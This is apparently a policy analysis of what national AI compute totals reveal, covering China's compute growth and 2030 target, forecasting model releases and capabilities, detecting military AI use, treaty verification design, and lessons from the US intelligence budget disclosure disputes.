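Estimates of growth in the world's AI compute measure either the stock of all AI chips or the chips sold each quarter, and the two grow at different rates.

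| Measure | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| China's official total | June 2025 to June 2026 | 2.8× |
| China's official total | September 2025 to September 2026 | 2.5× |
| China's official total | December 2025 to September 2026, annualised | 1.9× |
| World stock | 2025 | 3× |
| World stock | Year to mid-2026 | 2.6× |
| World sales per quarter | Since 2024 | 2.5× |

Epoch AI estimates that the world stock tripled in 2025. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* gives the later figure of 2.6, which counts all chips sold to date. China's official total thus grew about as fast as the world's stock in the year to mid-2026.

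China compares less favorably on the computing power it adds each quarter than on its total. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. China added about 266 EFLOPS in the third quarter of 2025 and 407 in the same quarter of 2026, only 1.5 times as much. A single pair of quarters is weak evidence. Still, an analyst who compared the 2.8-fold growth in China's total with the 2.5-fold growth in worldwide quarterly sales would be comparing a stock with a flow, and would wrongly conclude that China was pulling ahead.

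### The 2030 target

In August 2026 China published a five-year plan for its communications sector that targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing by 2030. TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026) names MIIT as the ministry that set the target.

The target of 9,800 EFLOPS is 6.2 times the total at the end of 2025, so reaching it in five years takes growth of 44 percent a year. China would pass it around the end of 2027 at the 2.8-fold pace of the year to June 2026, or in late 2028 at the slower pace of the first nine months of 2026. From October 2026 onwards, China needs to add about 424 EFLOPS a quarter, only 4 percent more than it added in the third quarter, so it could meet the target with almost no further growth in construction.

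People's Daily nevertheless calls the target ambitious. Officials may simply have been cautious, since their superiors judge them against such numbers.

The planners may also have expected a shortage of chips. The target requires about 1.7 million H100e a year, roughly twice what Epoch AI thinks Huawei could make in 2026. Epoch's Venkat Somala puts Huawei's 2026 output at less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, and says the share could fall to around 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory. James (2026) reports in *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid* that the draft plan calls for 80 percent domestic chips, and warns that limited production could hold the plan back.

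A rival can't tell from the 9,800 figure which of these explanations is right. If it treats the target as a forecast, it could badly underestimate China's growth over the next two years.

The plan's cluster sizes are more useful for judging future training runs, because the size of the largest clusters indicates how large a run one site could support. The plan calls for clusters of 10,000 to more than 100,000 graphics processors. China already had 52 facilities with more than 10,000 AI chips each in September 2026, according to Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing expected to top 90 pct of total computing capacity* (2026).

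According to the same article, Liu Wenqiang, vice president of a research centre that co-organised the conference where he spoke, expects inference to make up 85 percent of intelligent computing by 2030. That would leave about 1,470 of the 9,800 EFLOPS for training and everything else, which is less than China's total at the end of 2025.

### From delivered chips to a released model

Using new chips to produce a new model takes time. A buyer has to install the chips in a building with enough power and cooling, and a developer then has to train, refine and test the model before releasing it.

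Installation can be quick. CoreWeave, an American cloud company, said in May 2025 that it took about three months to install new hardware, and by late 2025 it was doing so within weeks. But chip designers may record a sale before the cloud company receives the chips. Epoch AI estimates that of the 20 million H100e sold worldwide by the end of 2025, about 16 million were running if the average delay from sale to operation was one quarter, and 12 million if it was two. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) assumes a delay of four months for Huawei's chips.

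Securing power for a data center may take longer than getting chips. The newsletter article *China Mobile AI Cards* (Sean, 2026) cites a Chinese supplier that promised AI servers within 30 days, and industry sources who say that a data hall takes four to five months to build, while approval for the substation that powers it takes about 18 months. A research firm counted 13.6 percent of China's AI computing projects, by value, as delivered or running in the third quarter of 2026, and 71.6 percent as in planning or preparation.

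Everlyn and colleagues give a more optimistic account, in which China is largely free of power constraints and routinely completes 100-megawatt data centres in under a year. Both accounts could be true if developers apply for power long before they start building. Either way, an analyst can't assume that a newly announced data centre will be running within a few months.

The delay is shorter when measured from when a machine enters the official total, because by then someone has bought it and probably installed it. Some machines may still be waiting for power. At Huawei's Horinger site, Cottier and Bye found one building that was complete but not yet operating in September 2026, and they expected it to start by December.

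| Step | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
| From entering the total to running | 0 months | 3 months |
| Main training run | 1 month | 9 months |
| Post-training, testing and release | 1 month | 6 months |
| Total | 2 months | 18 months |

The short figure for the training run is based on Meituan's LongCat-2.0, and the long one on Epoch's estimate of the longest worthwhile run. The time given for the last step is a guess, because few outsiders see a developer's work before release.

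The three delays are unlikely to be all short or all long. If each row is a 90 percent range and the errors are independent, the total is about 5 to 15 months. xAI was at the fast end, releasing Grok 4 about five months after Epoch's February 2025 count of the chips at Colossus 1.

### Dating a model from a jump in the total

A rival that sees a sudden rise in a country's total could therefore infer that a large model might arrive within the next year or so. It would learn of the rise soon after the machines arrived, since Xinhua published the end-of-June figure on 20 July 2026. But a ten-month window is too wide for dating the next model to within a quarter.

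The jump also has to be large enough to notice. China's quarterly additions since mid-2025 have ranged from about 266 to 536 EFLOPS, with a standard deviation of about 110. A new cluster of 100,000 Huawei 910C chips, at 0.76 H100e each, would add only 75 EFLOPS, too little to distinguish from normal quarterly variation. For an addition to stand out by two standard deviations, a developer would have to install more than 220,000 H100e in one quarter, nearly twice the capacity of the large VNET site in Inner Mongolia.

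The largest jump so far, in the last quarter of 2025, shows how easily an analyst could wrongly credit a new model to an increase in compute. The 5-to-15-month window would have led them to expect a major model between the end of May 2026 and March 2027, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. But on Cunningham's estimate of its training compute, a 100-day run would have needed 8 to 14 EFLOPS, less than 3 percent of the increase. Moonshot could have found that much capacity without the jump. Chinese companies also release strong models so often that almost any ten-month window would contain one.

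Frequent reports of computation performed might reveal more. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, warns that a sequence of aggregate reports may show the rhythm of a laboratory's experiments, which a rival could combine with other evidence to infer development schedules. This is more plausible for one laboratory than for a country. If China's fleet performs about 5.5 × 10^27 FLOP a year, a 100-day run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP would account for about 6 percent of the national figure while it lasted. A rival might notice the run if the developer used chips that would otherwise be idle, but the national figure would hardly change if the developer took chips from other work.

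### Forecasts that tie ability to compute growth

An analyst might use the growth rate to forecast general progress instead of trying to date particular models. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) gives a formula for this. It uses time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, measured in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. From 2019 to 2025, the longest time horizon doubled about every seven months.

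In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by an efficiency factor for better algorithms. Researchers find those algorithms by running experiments, which also take compute. If training and experiments both keep a constant share of research and development (R&D) compute, the result is:

growth of time horizon = e × (1 + r) × growth of R&D compute

Here e is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1 percent and the algorithms stay the same. One estimate puts e at about 0.45, so ten times as much training compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long. The constant r is the growth in algorithmic efficiency produced by each unit of growth in experimental compute, and another estimate puts it at about 0.95. Growth rates here are logarithmic, so when growth halves, each doubling takes twice as long.

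If compute growth halves, growth in the time horizon halves too. Allowing for human researchers, whose numbers might keep growing, reduces the drop to about 45 percent. OpenAI's compute and its models' time horizon grew at nearly the same rate, so the two should have similar doubling times. If Chinese developers' R&D compute grew with the national total, their models' time horizon would double about every 8 months at the 2.8-fold pace and every 23 months at the pace that the 2030 target requires.

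Suppose a country declares 20 percent more compute than its rival expected, and its R&D compute is also 20 percent higher. By the same rule, the time horizon should eventually be about 20 percent longer, which is less than two months of progress at the historical rate.

Slowdowns that last for years matter much more. Whitfill and colleagues applied the formula to OpenAI's own spending projections, under which its compute growth slows from about 2028. A model that can complete a month-long task half the time would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent reliability, it would arrive seven years later than the simple trend suggests.

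The evidence for a constant e is limited. It comes from comparing models of different sizes in two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. A single slope fitted the 30 data points well, with some levelling off among the largest models. In a forecast that allowed for diminishing returns, a slowdown delayed the week-long task by seven years instead of two. So even a forecaster who knew future compute exactly would be unsure of the date by several years.

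Recent history fits the formula poorly. Epoch AI finds that progress on its capabilities index sped up by 90 percent in April 2024, and that METR's time horizon grew 40 percent faster from October 2024, even though growth in world chip sales had fallen by more than half since 2023. The acceleration coincided with the rise of reasoning models and greater use of reinforcement learning, and nobody could have inferred either from a compute total.

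The leading developers' compute also grew faster than the world's. OpenAI's roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. More recently, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put growth in compute spending at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. Growth in a national total can therefore understate growth at the companies that matter most, at least until their share of the world's compute is too large to keep rising.

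The model also assumes that compute limits research more than labour does, which rules out AI systems that speed up AI research without extra chips. This assumption looks weaker in late 2026 than it did a year earlier. By October, the value of the coding agents that OpenAI's researchers used was doubling roughly every month, according to Epoch AI. If the agents' work produces better algorithms, models could improve quickly while the national compute total grows slowly.

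### False signals

A country's total often rises for reasons unrelated to a new model, since developers may need the chips to serve users. A report by the market researcher IDC and the Chinese server maker Inspur attributes much of China's compute growth to AI agents, which read and write far more text than chatbots do, according to China Daily's *Nation's AI rise seen boosting intelligent computing power* (2026). The total can also understate growth in the capacity to run agents. Li estimates that this capacity grew 4.6-fold worldwide in a year when raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

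A company that expects tighter export controls may buy chips early and stockpile them. A total of installed machines would exclude these chips at first, then jump when the company installed them. Sean reports that China's computing capacity rose by 146 percent in a year while power use rose by only 35 percent. Newer chips do more work per watt, which could explain part of the difference, but many of the added machines may also have been idle.

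Late counting has a similar effect. If officials found existing data centres and added them to the total in late 2025, part of that quarter's 536 EFLOPS was already in use when the series began. A pause in growth can also mislead. Epoch cautions that signs of slower growth in world chip sales may reflect a temporary lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips ships.

Changes of definition can cause the largest errors. The apparent ninefold jump of early 2025 was probably due to a new number format. An analyst who put that jump into the time-horizon formula would have predicted about 22 months of progress in six months.

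The American rule of November 2026 against renting chips to Chinese firms could produce another false signal. If those firms lost the roughly one million H100e they rented abroad and replaced all of it at home, China's official total would rise by about 1,000 EFLOPS, or 39 percent of the September figure, but its developers would have no more compute than before. China may not be able to get enough chips to replace it all, in which case the official total could rise while its developers' compute fell.

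## Looking for military AI in a national total

Armed forces use much the same chips as companies do, so a national total may include military machines without listing them. To find them, a rival could add up all the civilian use it can identify and subtract that from the total:

residual = declared total − identified civilian use

The residual might be military. It might also be idle chips, civilian work that the analyst missed, or an error in either number.

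China's official total for June 2026 equals about 2.21 million H100 equivalents (H100e). In his demand estimate for ChinaTalk, Corvino allotted 45,000 H100e, about 2 percent of that total, to government surveillance, military-adjacent AI and industrial systems combined. He said he was least confident in this number. If an analyst subtracts estimated civilian use from the total to find what remains for this category, a 10 percent error in the civilian estimate would be about 217,000 H100e, nearly five times his figure for the whole category.

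However, the 45,000 figure is for chips working around the clock, while the national total counts installed chips. Corvino assumes that installed chips are busy 55 percent of the time, so the category would need about 82,000 installed chips, or 3.7 percent of the total. The 10 percent error is still 2.6 times as large as that. Only some of the 82,000 would be military, because the category also includes tracking people across 600 to 700 million surveillance cameras.

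Even if the declared total is exact, military use has to be large before an analyst can distinguish it from errors in the civilian sum. The table shows how large, if the residual has to exceed zero by two standard deviations:

| Standard error of the civilian sum | Smallest detectable military use (H100e) | Share of China's total |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 43,000 | 2% |
| 5% | 201,000 | 9% |
| 10% | 368,000 | 17% |
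| 25% | 737,000 | 33% |

Outsiders' estimates of compute are uncertain by far more than 1 percent. Epoch AI's 90 percent range for OpenAI, one of the best-documented civilian users, runs from 1.25 to 2.19 million H100e.

An analyst who adds up known workloads instead of known users gets an even less useful residual. Without the surveillance and military category, the workloads Corvino identified need about 476,000 H100e. Subtracting that from the official total leaves 1.73 million H100e, about 21 times what he allowed for that category. Most of these chips are presumably idle, awaiting installation or doing civilian work that he missed, so a rival that counted them all as military would be badly wrong.

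And since China's official figure probably leaves out military facilities, subtraction could reveal only the military work done in civilian data centres.

### When subtraction would work

Subtraction works better for a country with few civilian users. A state might declare 20,000 H100e when public records show that two cloud companies and a research centre have 12,000 between them, give or take 600. The remaining 8,000 can't be an accounting error, but they could belong to a company the analyst doesn't know about.

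A sudden rise is easier to interpret than a level, because some errors cancel out. If an analyst overlooks the same 200,000 civilian chips every quarter, the residual is always too high, but its change between quarters is correct. In China, though, ordinary construction varies so much that a new programme would have to add more than 220,000 H100e in one quarter to stand out in the total.

A very large military cluster could also show up in the national total. The smallest cluster that an analyst with a 10 percent error could detect is 368,000 H100e, which would need about 770 megawatts at the ratio of chips to power at Huawei's Horinger site. Satellite images would probably reveal a cluster that large before an analyst could detect it by subtraction.

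If the state reports its military chips on a separate line, a rival has no need to subtract anything.

### How much compute military AI needs

A training run for a frontier military model the size of xAI's Grok 4 run, about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, would occupy 293,000 H100e for 100 days at 20 percent utilisation. That is 13 percent of China's June 2026 total, and an analyst who knew civilian use to within 7 percent could notice the run.

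There is little public evidence that China's armed forces do this. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) say that, to their knowledge, commercial laboratories rather than the government develop China's most capable models. They found that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) seeks versions of those models for its own purposes.

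Adapting an existing model takes far less compute. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen H100s for work on electromagnetic and infrared modelling with a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and a smaller one from Alibaba. Sixteen H100s at 35 percent utilisation could train the larger model on a billion tokens of new data in about 21 hours, by the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token. They would make up 0.0007 percent of the national total. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would not require a state to declare them, because it covers only clusters of more than 16 H100e.

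Weapons may run small models on onboard chips. A national total based on servers leaves these chips out, and including them would hardly change it. A million drones, each with a hundredth of an H100's speed, would add only 10,000 H100e. Yet such drones could matter more in a battle than a data centre with much more compute.

Giving soldiers chatbots doesn't take much compute either. The US Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, wants to put leading AI models in the hands of its three million military and civilian personnel. Corvino estimates that 300 million casual users, at about 1,000 tokens a day each, need about 1,000 H100e, so three million such users would need about ten.

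AI agents would use much more. If agents processed a million tokens a day for each of the three million people, they would need 10,000 H100e at the same efficiency, or about 156,000 at the lower efficiency that Corvino assumes for business customers. The larger figure is roughly 1 percent of the American total. The Pentagon does not yet use agents on this scale. In September 2026 an official complained that users of GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work, could not build agents, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

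### Where American military AI runs

The Pentagon uses commercial frontier models on classified and unclassified networks. After a dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use, it began replacing the company's models. By September 2026 about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models, according to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Users of Maven, a military system supplied by Palantir, now have OpenAI's and xAI's models instead.

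The armed forces can therefore change their most capable AI within months without adding a chip to the national total. The Department of War's strategy also requires vendors to supply their newest models within 30 days of public release. A rival would learn more about the models used in American military systems by testing the public versions than by counting the country's chips.

The Pentagon is also seeking much more hardware of its own. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* describes a $29.5 billion request for the 2027 fiscal year. The money would replace scattered clusters with government-owned computers in hardened buildings approved for classified work. If half of it went on servers at the price in the Supermicro smuggling case, about $17,700 per H100e, it would buy about 830,000 H100e, or between 5 and 6 percent of the American total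 at the end of 2025.

Congress may not provide the money. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request* reports that the budget line had no funding in the previous two years and depends entirely on a special budget procedure called reconciliation. *'A terrible risk'* (Novelly, 2026) reports that in June, senators who oversee spending doubted that another defence reconciliation bill would pass. But a rival can read the request whether or not Congress funds it, and would notice a new $4.2 billion budget line much more easily than the chips it could buy, which would be at most about 240,000 H100e in a total of 15 million.

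Other projects mix military and civilian use. Amazon plans to spend up to $50 billion on nearly 1.3 gigawatts of computing for the US government, including regions cleared for secret and top-secret work. That much capacity could support up to 1.8 million H100e of recent Nvidia chips. But Amazon's government customers include civilian agencies, and its listed uses include drug discovery and energy research. The Department of War also intends to use a computing platform from the Genesis Mission, a federal programme for AI in science. Even an analyst who knew the exact number of chips in such facilities couldn't tell how many were being used for military work.

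The U.S. Army is planning huge data centres on its own land. At Fort Bliss in Texas, the investment firm Carlyle would build and run a site that starts with about 100 megawatts of computing. Army officials expect the complex to need 3 gigawatts by 2029, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Carlyle would use most of the capacity for its own business, and the military would have a more secure portion. *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (U.S. Army, 2026) describes a similar project at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, due to start in fiscal year 2029. Neither deal was final when the Army announced them in March.

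Bisnow's *Army Taps KKR And Carlyle For $4B Of Data Centers* says that the Army will be entitled to a percentage of each site's capacity, so a rival that saw the Fort Bliss site from space and counted it all as military would greatly overestimate the Army's share. A rival would learn more about military AI from that percentage than from the national total.

### What Chinese procurement records show

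China's military doesn't publish comparable budgets, but it does publish requests for bids. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. Most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments and prototypes. But some had ambitious goals. One unit wanted a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

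These records are better evidence of what the PLA wants than of how much compute it has. They exclude classified documents, and Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons systems. McFaul and Bresnick, who studied requests for American chips, say they can't assess the scale of the PLA's use from public documents.

*PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the commercial intelligence firm WireScreen, reviews more than 3,800 military and government records from 2019 to 2025. In the largest contract it reports, the National University of Defense Technology awarded about $55 million for a cluster of 474 computers. If each had eight chips as fast as an H100, which is probably generous, the cluster would have about 3,800 H100e. That is less than 0.2 percent of China's total, so a rival could learn of the cluster from the contract but not by subtracting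 other known uses from the total.

Some purchases are harder to identify as military. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) describes universities and research institutes that used their academic status to justify imports and hid their ties to military and intelligence bodies. Buyers often included restricted Nvidia chips in large orders for many products. An analyst adding up civilian use could easily count these chips as academic, which would make the residual too small.

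### Military work on shared machines

The PLA can sometimes rent computing time instead of buying chips. WireScreen found that the PLA's Joint Logistics Support Force had awarded a contract worth about $2.8 million for computing time from Paratera, a commercial supplier. At $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, that would pay for 100 to 200 chips running continuously for a year. The military sends its jobs to chips that stay in a commercial data centre. The national total is the same whether those chips are used to design missiles or recommend videos.

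An analyst who classified chips by owner would count Paratera's as civilian and subtract all their compute, including the hours of military use. To avoid this error, the analyst would need the company's customer list, and even the list might name only an intermediary. McFaul and Bresnick found another PLA unit seeking supercomputer time from a supplier that could provide older Nvidia chips.

Strider's *China’s AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025) says that China's new large AI data centres are already serving military applications. Strider is a commercial intelligence firm, and its claim does not specify what fraction of the centres' work is military.

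Military compute is also hard to define. PLA units now request DeepSeek models, which were trained on civilian chips and are used mostly by civilians. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2024), in *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration*, point out that developers can adapt one base model to very different uses, so having the technology doesn't show what its owner intends. An analyst who counted DeepSeek's training as civilian would leave out most of the compute behind a military system, but counting it as military would mean classifying much of China's AI industry as military too.

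### Mobilisation in a crisis

A rival planning for war may care less about how many chips a country's military uses today than about how many it could take over. A national total is useful for that purpose without subtracting civilian chips, because the military could take those over too.

If China's government commandeered a tenth of the country's June 2026 capacity, it would have about 221,000 H100e, almost three times what Corvino's estimate implies for surveillance, military-adjacent and industrial AI together. At the efficiency he assumes for business customers, those chips could process about 4.2 trillion tokens a day, enough for four million AI agents to search for software flaws or sort through intelligence using a million tokens each.

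The United States' AI Action Plan calls for rules that would give the Defense Department priority access to commercial computing in a national emergency (Defense One, 2025). The Defense Production Act of 1950 already allows the president to buy AI chips and claim priority over other buyers (Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, 2024). China's government probably has at least as much influence over its own companies.

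The total overstates how much computing a government could use at short notice. Most commercial data centres lack approval for classified work, and moving military data into them would take time and create security risks. Chips rented abroad may be unavailable in a war, so a total that counts only chips on a country's own territory is a better guide to what it could mobilise. More computing also can't make up for a shortage of missiles or reconnaissance satellites.

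### Counting military chips separately

Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* proposes tracking only the compute each country uses to develop military AI, much as inspectors track nuclear material. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, consider a ban on all military AI unworkable, partly because AI is as general-purpose as electricity. But they list restrictions on computing hardware as one possible way to verify narrower limits.

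The Help Net Security article partly acknowledges a weakness in the comparison with nuclear material. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, inspectors could distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one with an identical first stage by measuring neutrons. A chip training a military model gives off no comparable signal, so inspectors would have to examine the work itself, which is far more sensitive than a count of machines. Without such checks, a state could report a small military figure and send the rest of its military work to commercial data centres.

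A separate military figure would also give a rival the number it was trying to find by subtraction. A state might not want to publish one, whether to hide a shortage of military chips or to avoid alarming its neighbours with a large stock. A series of such figures would reveal even more, because a new military programme would no longer be hidden by millions of civilian chips.

A treaty could instead exempt military chips from the declaration. This would reveal little about military computing power if rivals had only their own estimates of all the chips in the country. At the end of 2025, China's official figure was about 210,000 H100e below Zakaria's estimate for chips inside the country. Even if the official figure excluded all military machines, that gap would be an unreliable estimate of their capacity. The plausible range for chips in the country was roughly 1.4 to 2.7 million H100e,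 so the true difference could be anywhere from zero to about 1.1 million.

An exemption could reveal much more if the treaty also tracked chips from the factory onward. Suppose a register lists every chip a country makes or imports, and a separate declaration lists every chip in civilian hands. Apart from losses and scrapped machines, the difference is the military's stock, so negotiators who wanted to protect that number could disclose it by accident.

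The exemption would also create a large loophole. With 200,000 H100e in exempt facilities, a state could perform about 6 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days at 35 percent utilisation, which is more than training Grok 4 took and 600 times the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft. The boundary would be especially hard to draw at sites like Fort Bliss. Exempting the whole base would cover Carlyle's commercial computers, while exempting only the secure portion would mean inspectors needed a way to check where it ended.

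Including military chips in one combined total would close the loophole and reveal very little about the armed forces, as long as civilian use was much larger and known only to within several percent. But inspectors verifying the total would have to enter military sites or accept the state's word for the military part.

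## Combining totals with other evidence: the mosaic effect

A national compute total that reveals little by itself may reveal more to a rival that already has other information. This is called the mosaic effect. Governments have argued before about whether publishing a single total can have this effect, most fully in the case of the United States' intelligence budget.

The US intelligence budget is a single total covering more than a dozen agencies and thousands of programmes, much as a compute total covers many companies and data centres. Officials kept it secret for about fifty years, released it twice in the 1990s, and then went to court to withhold it. Since 2007 a law has required them to publish most of it.

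### The intelligence budget in court

In 1996 a commission set up by Congress recommended publishing the total intelligence budget every year, and President Clinton authorised its release. When the figure still didn't appear, Steven Aftergood, an analyst at the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy group, sued the CIA for it. His lawyer writes in *Plaintiff's Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Opposition to Summary Judgment* (Martin, 1999) that the agency announced the 1997 total, $26.6 billion, on the day its written justification was due. In March 1998, facing the threat of another lawsuit, it released that year's total, $26.7 billion.

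Aftergood then asked for the 1999 figures, and the CIA refused. George Tenet, then Director of Central Intelligence, gave the agency's reasons in *Declaration of George J. Tenet* (1998). He had considered the 1998 total safe to release because it was less than 0.4 percent higher than the previous one, and because the press had reported nothing that would link the change to a particular programme. But press reports put the 1999 budget at around $29 billion, a rise of almost 9 percent. Martin accused the CIA of trying to hide that increase from the public.

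Aftergood later sued for the 2002 total as well, and *Declaration of George J. Tenet* (Tenet, 2003) set out the case for secrecy in more detail.

### How a total could give secrets away

Tenet's main worry about trends was that a change in the budget shows how the government rates its own intelligence services. An increase suggests officials think the services are inadequate, a cut suggests they think the services have more than they need, and the size of the change shows how strongly they feel. A foreign analyst might also match an increase to a programme they had already heard about.

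Tenet also feared that rivals would use the total to test their own reconstructions of the budget. Congress hides intelligence money in a limited number of places inside other appropriations, mostly the Pentagon's. Analysts can add up the lines they suspect contain this money and compare the sum with the official total. Tenet argued that each further total would allow another test.

Suppose an analyst has 40 suspicious budget lines, any of which might be intelligence money. That gives 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, possible combinations. If the total could take any of 300 values, one published total leaves an average of 3.7 billion combinations that fit. A second total leaves about 12 million and a third about 41,000. After five totals, the correct combination should be almost the only one left. This calculation assumes that the same lines belong to the intelligence budget every year and that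 their amounts vary independently.

An official total also sets an upper limit. In his 2003 declaration, Tenet compared such a total to the border of a jigsaw puzzle. A rival who knows the total can tell whether pieces are missing and fit the known ones together more easily.

In his last example, Tenet cited his own public testimony to Congress in October 2002 that counterterrorism made up nearly 10 percent of the CIA's budget request for that year. He argued that this made it more important to keep the total secret, because anyone who knew both figures could multiply them to get the amount requested for counterterrorism. The example is weaker than it looks because the percentage applied to the CIA's request, while Aftergood had asked for the combined budget of all the agencies. A rival would also have needed to know the CIA's share of that budget.

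Tenet added that publishing the total would save foreign analysts the trouble of estimating it, so they could work on other American secrets.

### Aftergood's replies and the rulings

*Declaration of Steven Aftergood* (May 2003) called the intelligence budget total a "meta-aggregate" because it was the sum of three programme budgets that were themselves sums. Aftergood thought it absurd that anyone could work out one component among thousands from such a number. He added that the 2002 total would show no trend, since the CIA had not released the totals for the years on either side. In the spring of 2003, during a war, Congress had openly appropriated at least $1.77 billion for classified programmes.

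The most direct evidence came from John Pike, a budget analyst at FAS. The CIA had submitted one of Pike's reconstructions to the court as an example of the work that official totals would help. Pike replied that he had tried and failed to use the 1997 and 1998 totals to locate specific amounts in the published budget. One reason was that the contents of the total kept changing. Martin quoted an earlier intelligence director, James Woolsey, who had described military tactical intelligence as a "loose amalgamation of activities that may vary from year to year". In the made-up example, each new total would test a different set of lines, so the tests could not be combined.

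Martin argued that a single published line for all intelligence spending would protect the details better than scattering the money across the budget did, because the scattered lines gave analysts more numbers to work with. She also noted that Britain and Australia already published their totals.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for the CIA anyway in November 1999. In the court's *Memorandum Opinion*, the judge accepted that Tenet could not be certain of harm, but held that the law did not require certainty. He deferred to Tenet's view that a third consecutive total would give adversaries too much information about trends, and wrote that Aftergood had offered no conclusive evidence that reconstruction was implausible. Such evidence was hard for Aftergood to provide because part of Tenet's reasoning was in classified declarations that only the judge could read. Another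 judge ruled for the CIA in the second case in February 2004, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *FAS FOIA Lawsuit for Disclosure of 2002 Intelligence Budget Total*.

Meanwhile, outsiders were estimating the total intelligence budget quite well. The American Prospect's *top secret sometimes* (2002) reported that one could get a fairly accurate figure by working backwards from the Pentagon's budget. In December 2004 the arms control analyst Jeffrey Lewis estimated the total at about $41 billion. A senior intelligence official then let slip at a conference that it was $44 billion, according to Lewis's *$44 B Intelligence Budget* (2005). If both numbers refer to the same year, his estimate was 7 percent too low. Any damage from releasing the official figure would then have had to come from correcting an error of about that size.

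### What publication has shown since 2007

In 2007 Congress followed a 9/11 Commission recommendation and ordered the Director of National Intelligence to publish the amount appropriated for the National Intelligence Program within 30 days of the end of each fiscal year. The program covers the CIA and the other national agencies. The Pentagon publishes a separate total for its Military Intelligence Program, although the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that no statute requires this.

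The National Intelligence Program received $73.3 billion for 2025, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *DNI Releases Appropriated Budget Figure For 2025 National Intelligence Program* (2025). The Military Intelligence Program received $30.9 billion for 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Releases $30.9 Billion Fiscal Year 2026 Military Intelligence Program* (2026).

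These releases go far beyond what Tenet considered safe. ODNI's *U.S. Intelligence Community Budget* gives yearly figures from 2006 to 2025, and the national programme's appropriation changed by more than 1 percent in 18 of the 19 intervals. For 2027 the Pentagon requested $50 billion for military intelligence, 62 percent more than Congress had appropriated for 2026. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request* nevertheless concludes that publishing the figure does not jeopardise any classified activity. A rival can infer from the figure that the Pentagon either wants a large expansion or has moved existing programmes into this part of the budget, but not which programmes would get the money.

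A leak in 2013 gave a better test of what outsiders had worked out. Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency, gave journalists a detailed breakdown of that year's $52.6 billion request for the national programme. Although the government had by then been publishing totals for six years, the CIA's part was $14.7 billion, which The Independent reported was far above outside estimates. The documents also showed a covert action budget of about $2.6 billion, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Agency Budgets Revealed in Washington Post*.

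The leak also supports Tenet's point about percentages. The Hill's *CIA gets growing chunk of $53B 'black budget' for intelligence* gives the CIA's share as 28 percent, and 28 percent of $52.6 billion is $14.7 billion. Anyone who knew that share could have calculated the CIA's budget from the total, but it seems nobody outside the government had a good estimate of the share.

This evidence is limited because the outside estimates came from people using public sources, whereas a foreign intelligence service could combine the total with stolen documents. A service that succeeded would keep quiet, and the United States might never find out, or might classify the damage if it did. Still, officials who could see the classified evidence have kept publishing the military figure voluntarily, which they probably would not have done if they knew of serious harm. Their continued publication is much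 weaker evidence that no undetected harm occurred.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Spending*, opponents of disclosure also feared that the government could not stop at the total, because people would ask what it included and the answers would reveal secrets. They were partly right, since the 2007 law covered one number a year and the government now publishes four, a request and an appropriation for each of two programmes. It has not published individual agencies' budgets, although the 9/11 Commission wanted those released too. A state that declares its compute should expect the same questions, because nobody can interpret a compute total without knowing the number format and which machines it covers.

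### Tenet's mechanisms applied to compute

The argument about self-assessment applies poorly to installed compute. Congress decides how much to spend on intelligence, so a change in the budget reflects an official judgement, but a country's compute total changes mostly because companies buy chips to serve their customers. A treaty that required states to declare *planned* capacity would come much closer to Tenet's case, because the plan would reflect what the government thought it needed. A separate figure for military chips would also come much closer.

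Testing reconstructions carries over better. A precise official total would help outsiders improve Zakaria's estimate of the chips inside China, which has three parts: 463,000 H100e bought legally, 452,000 smuggled and 904,000 made in China. If the errors in the three parts are independent and roughly bell-shaped, an analyst can correct each part as follows:

revised estimate = old estimate + (variance of that part ÷ variance of the sum) × (declared total − expected total)

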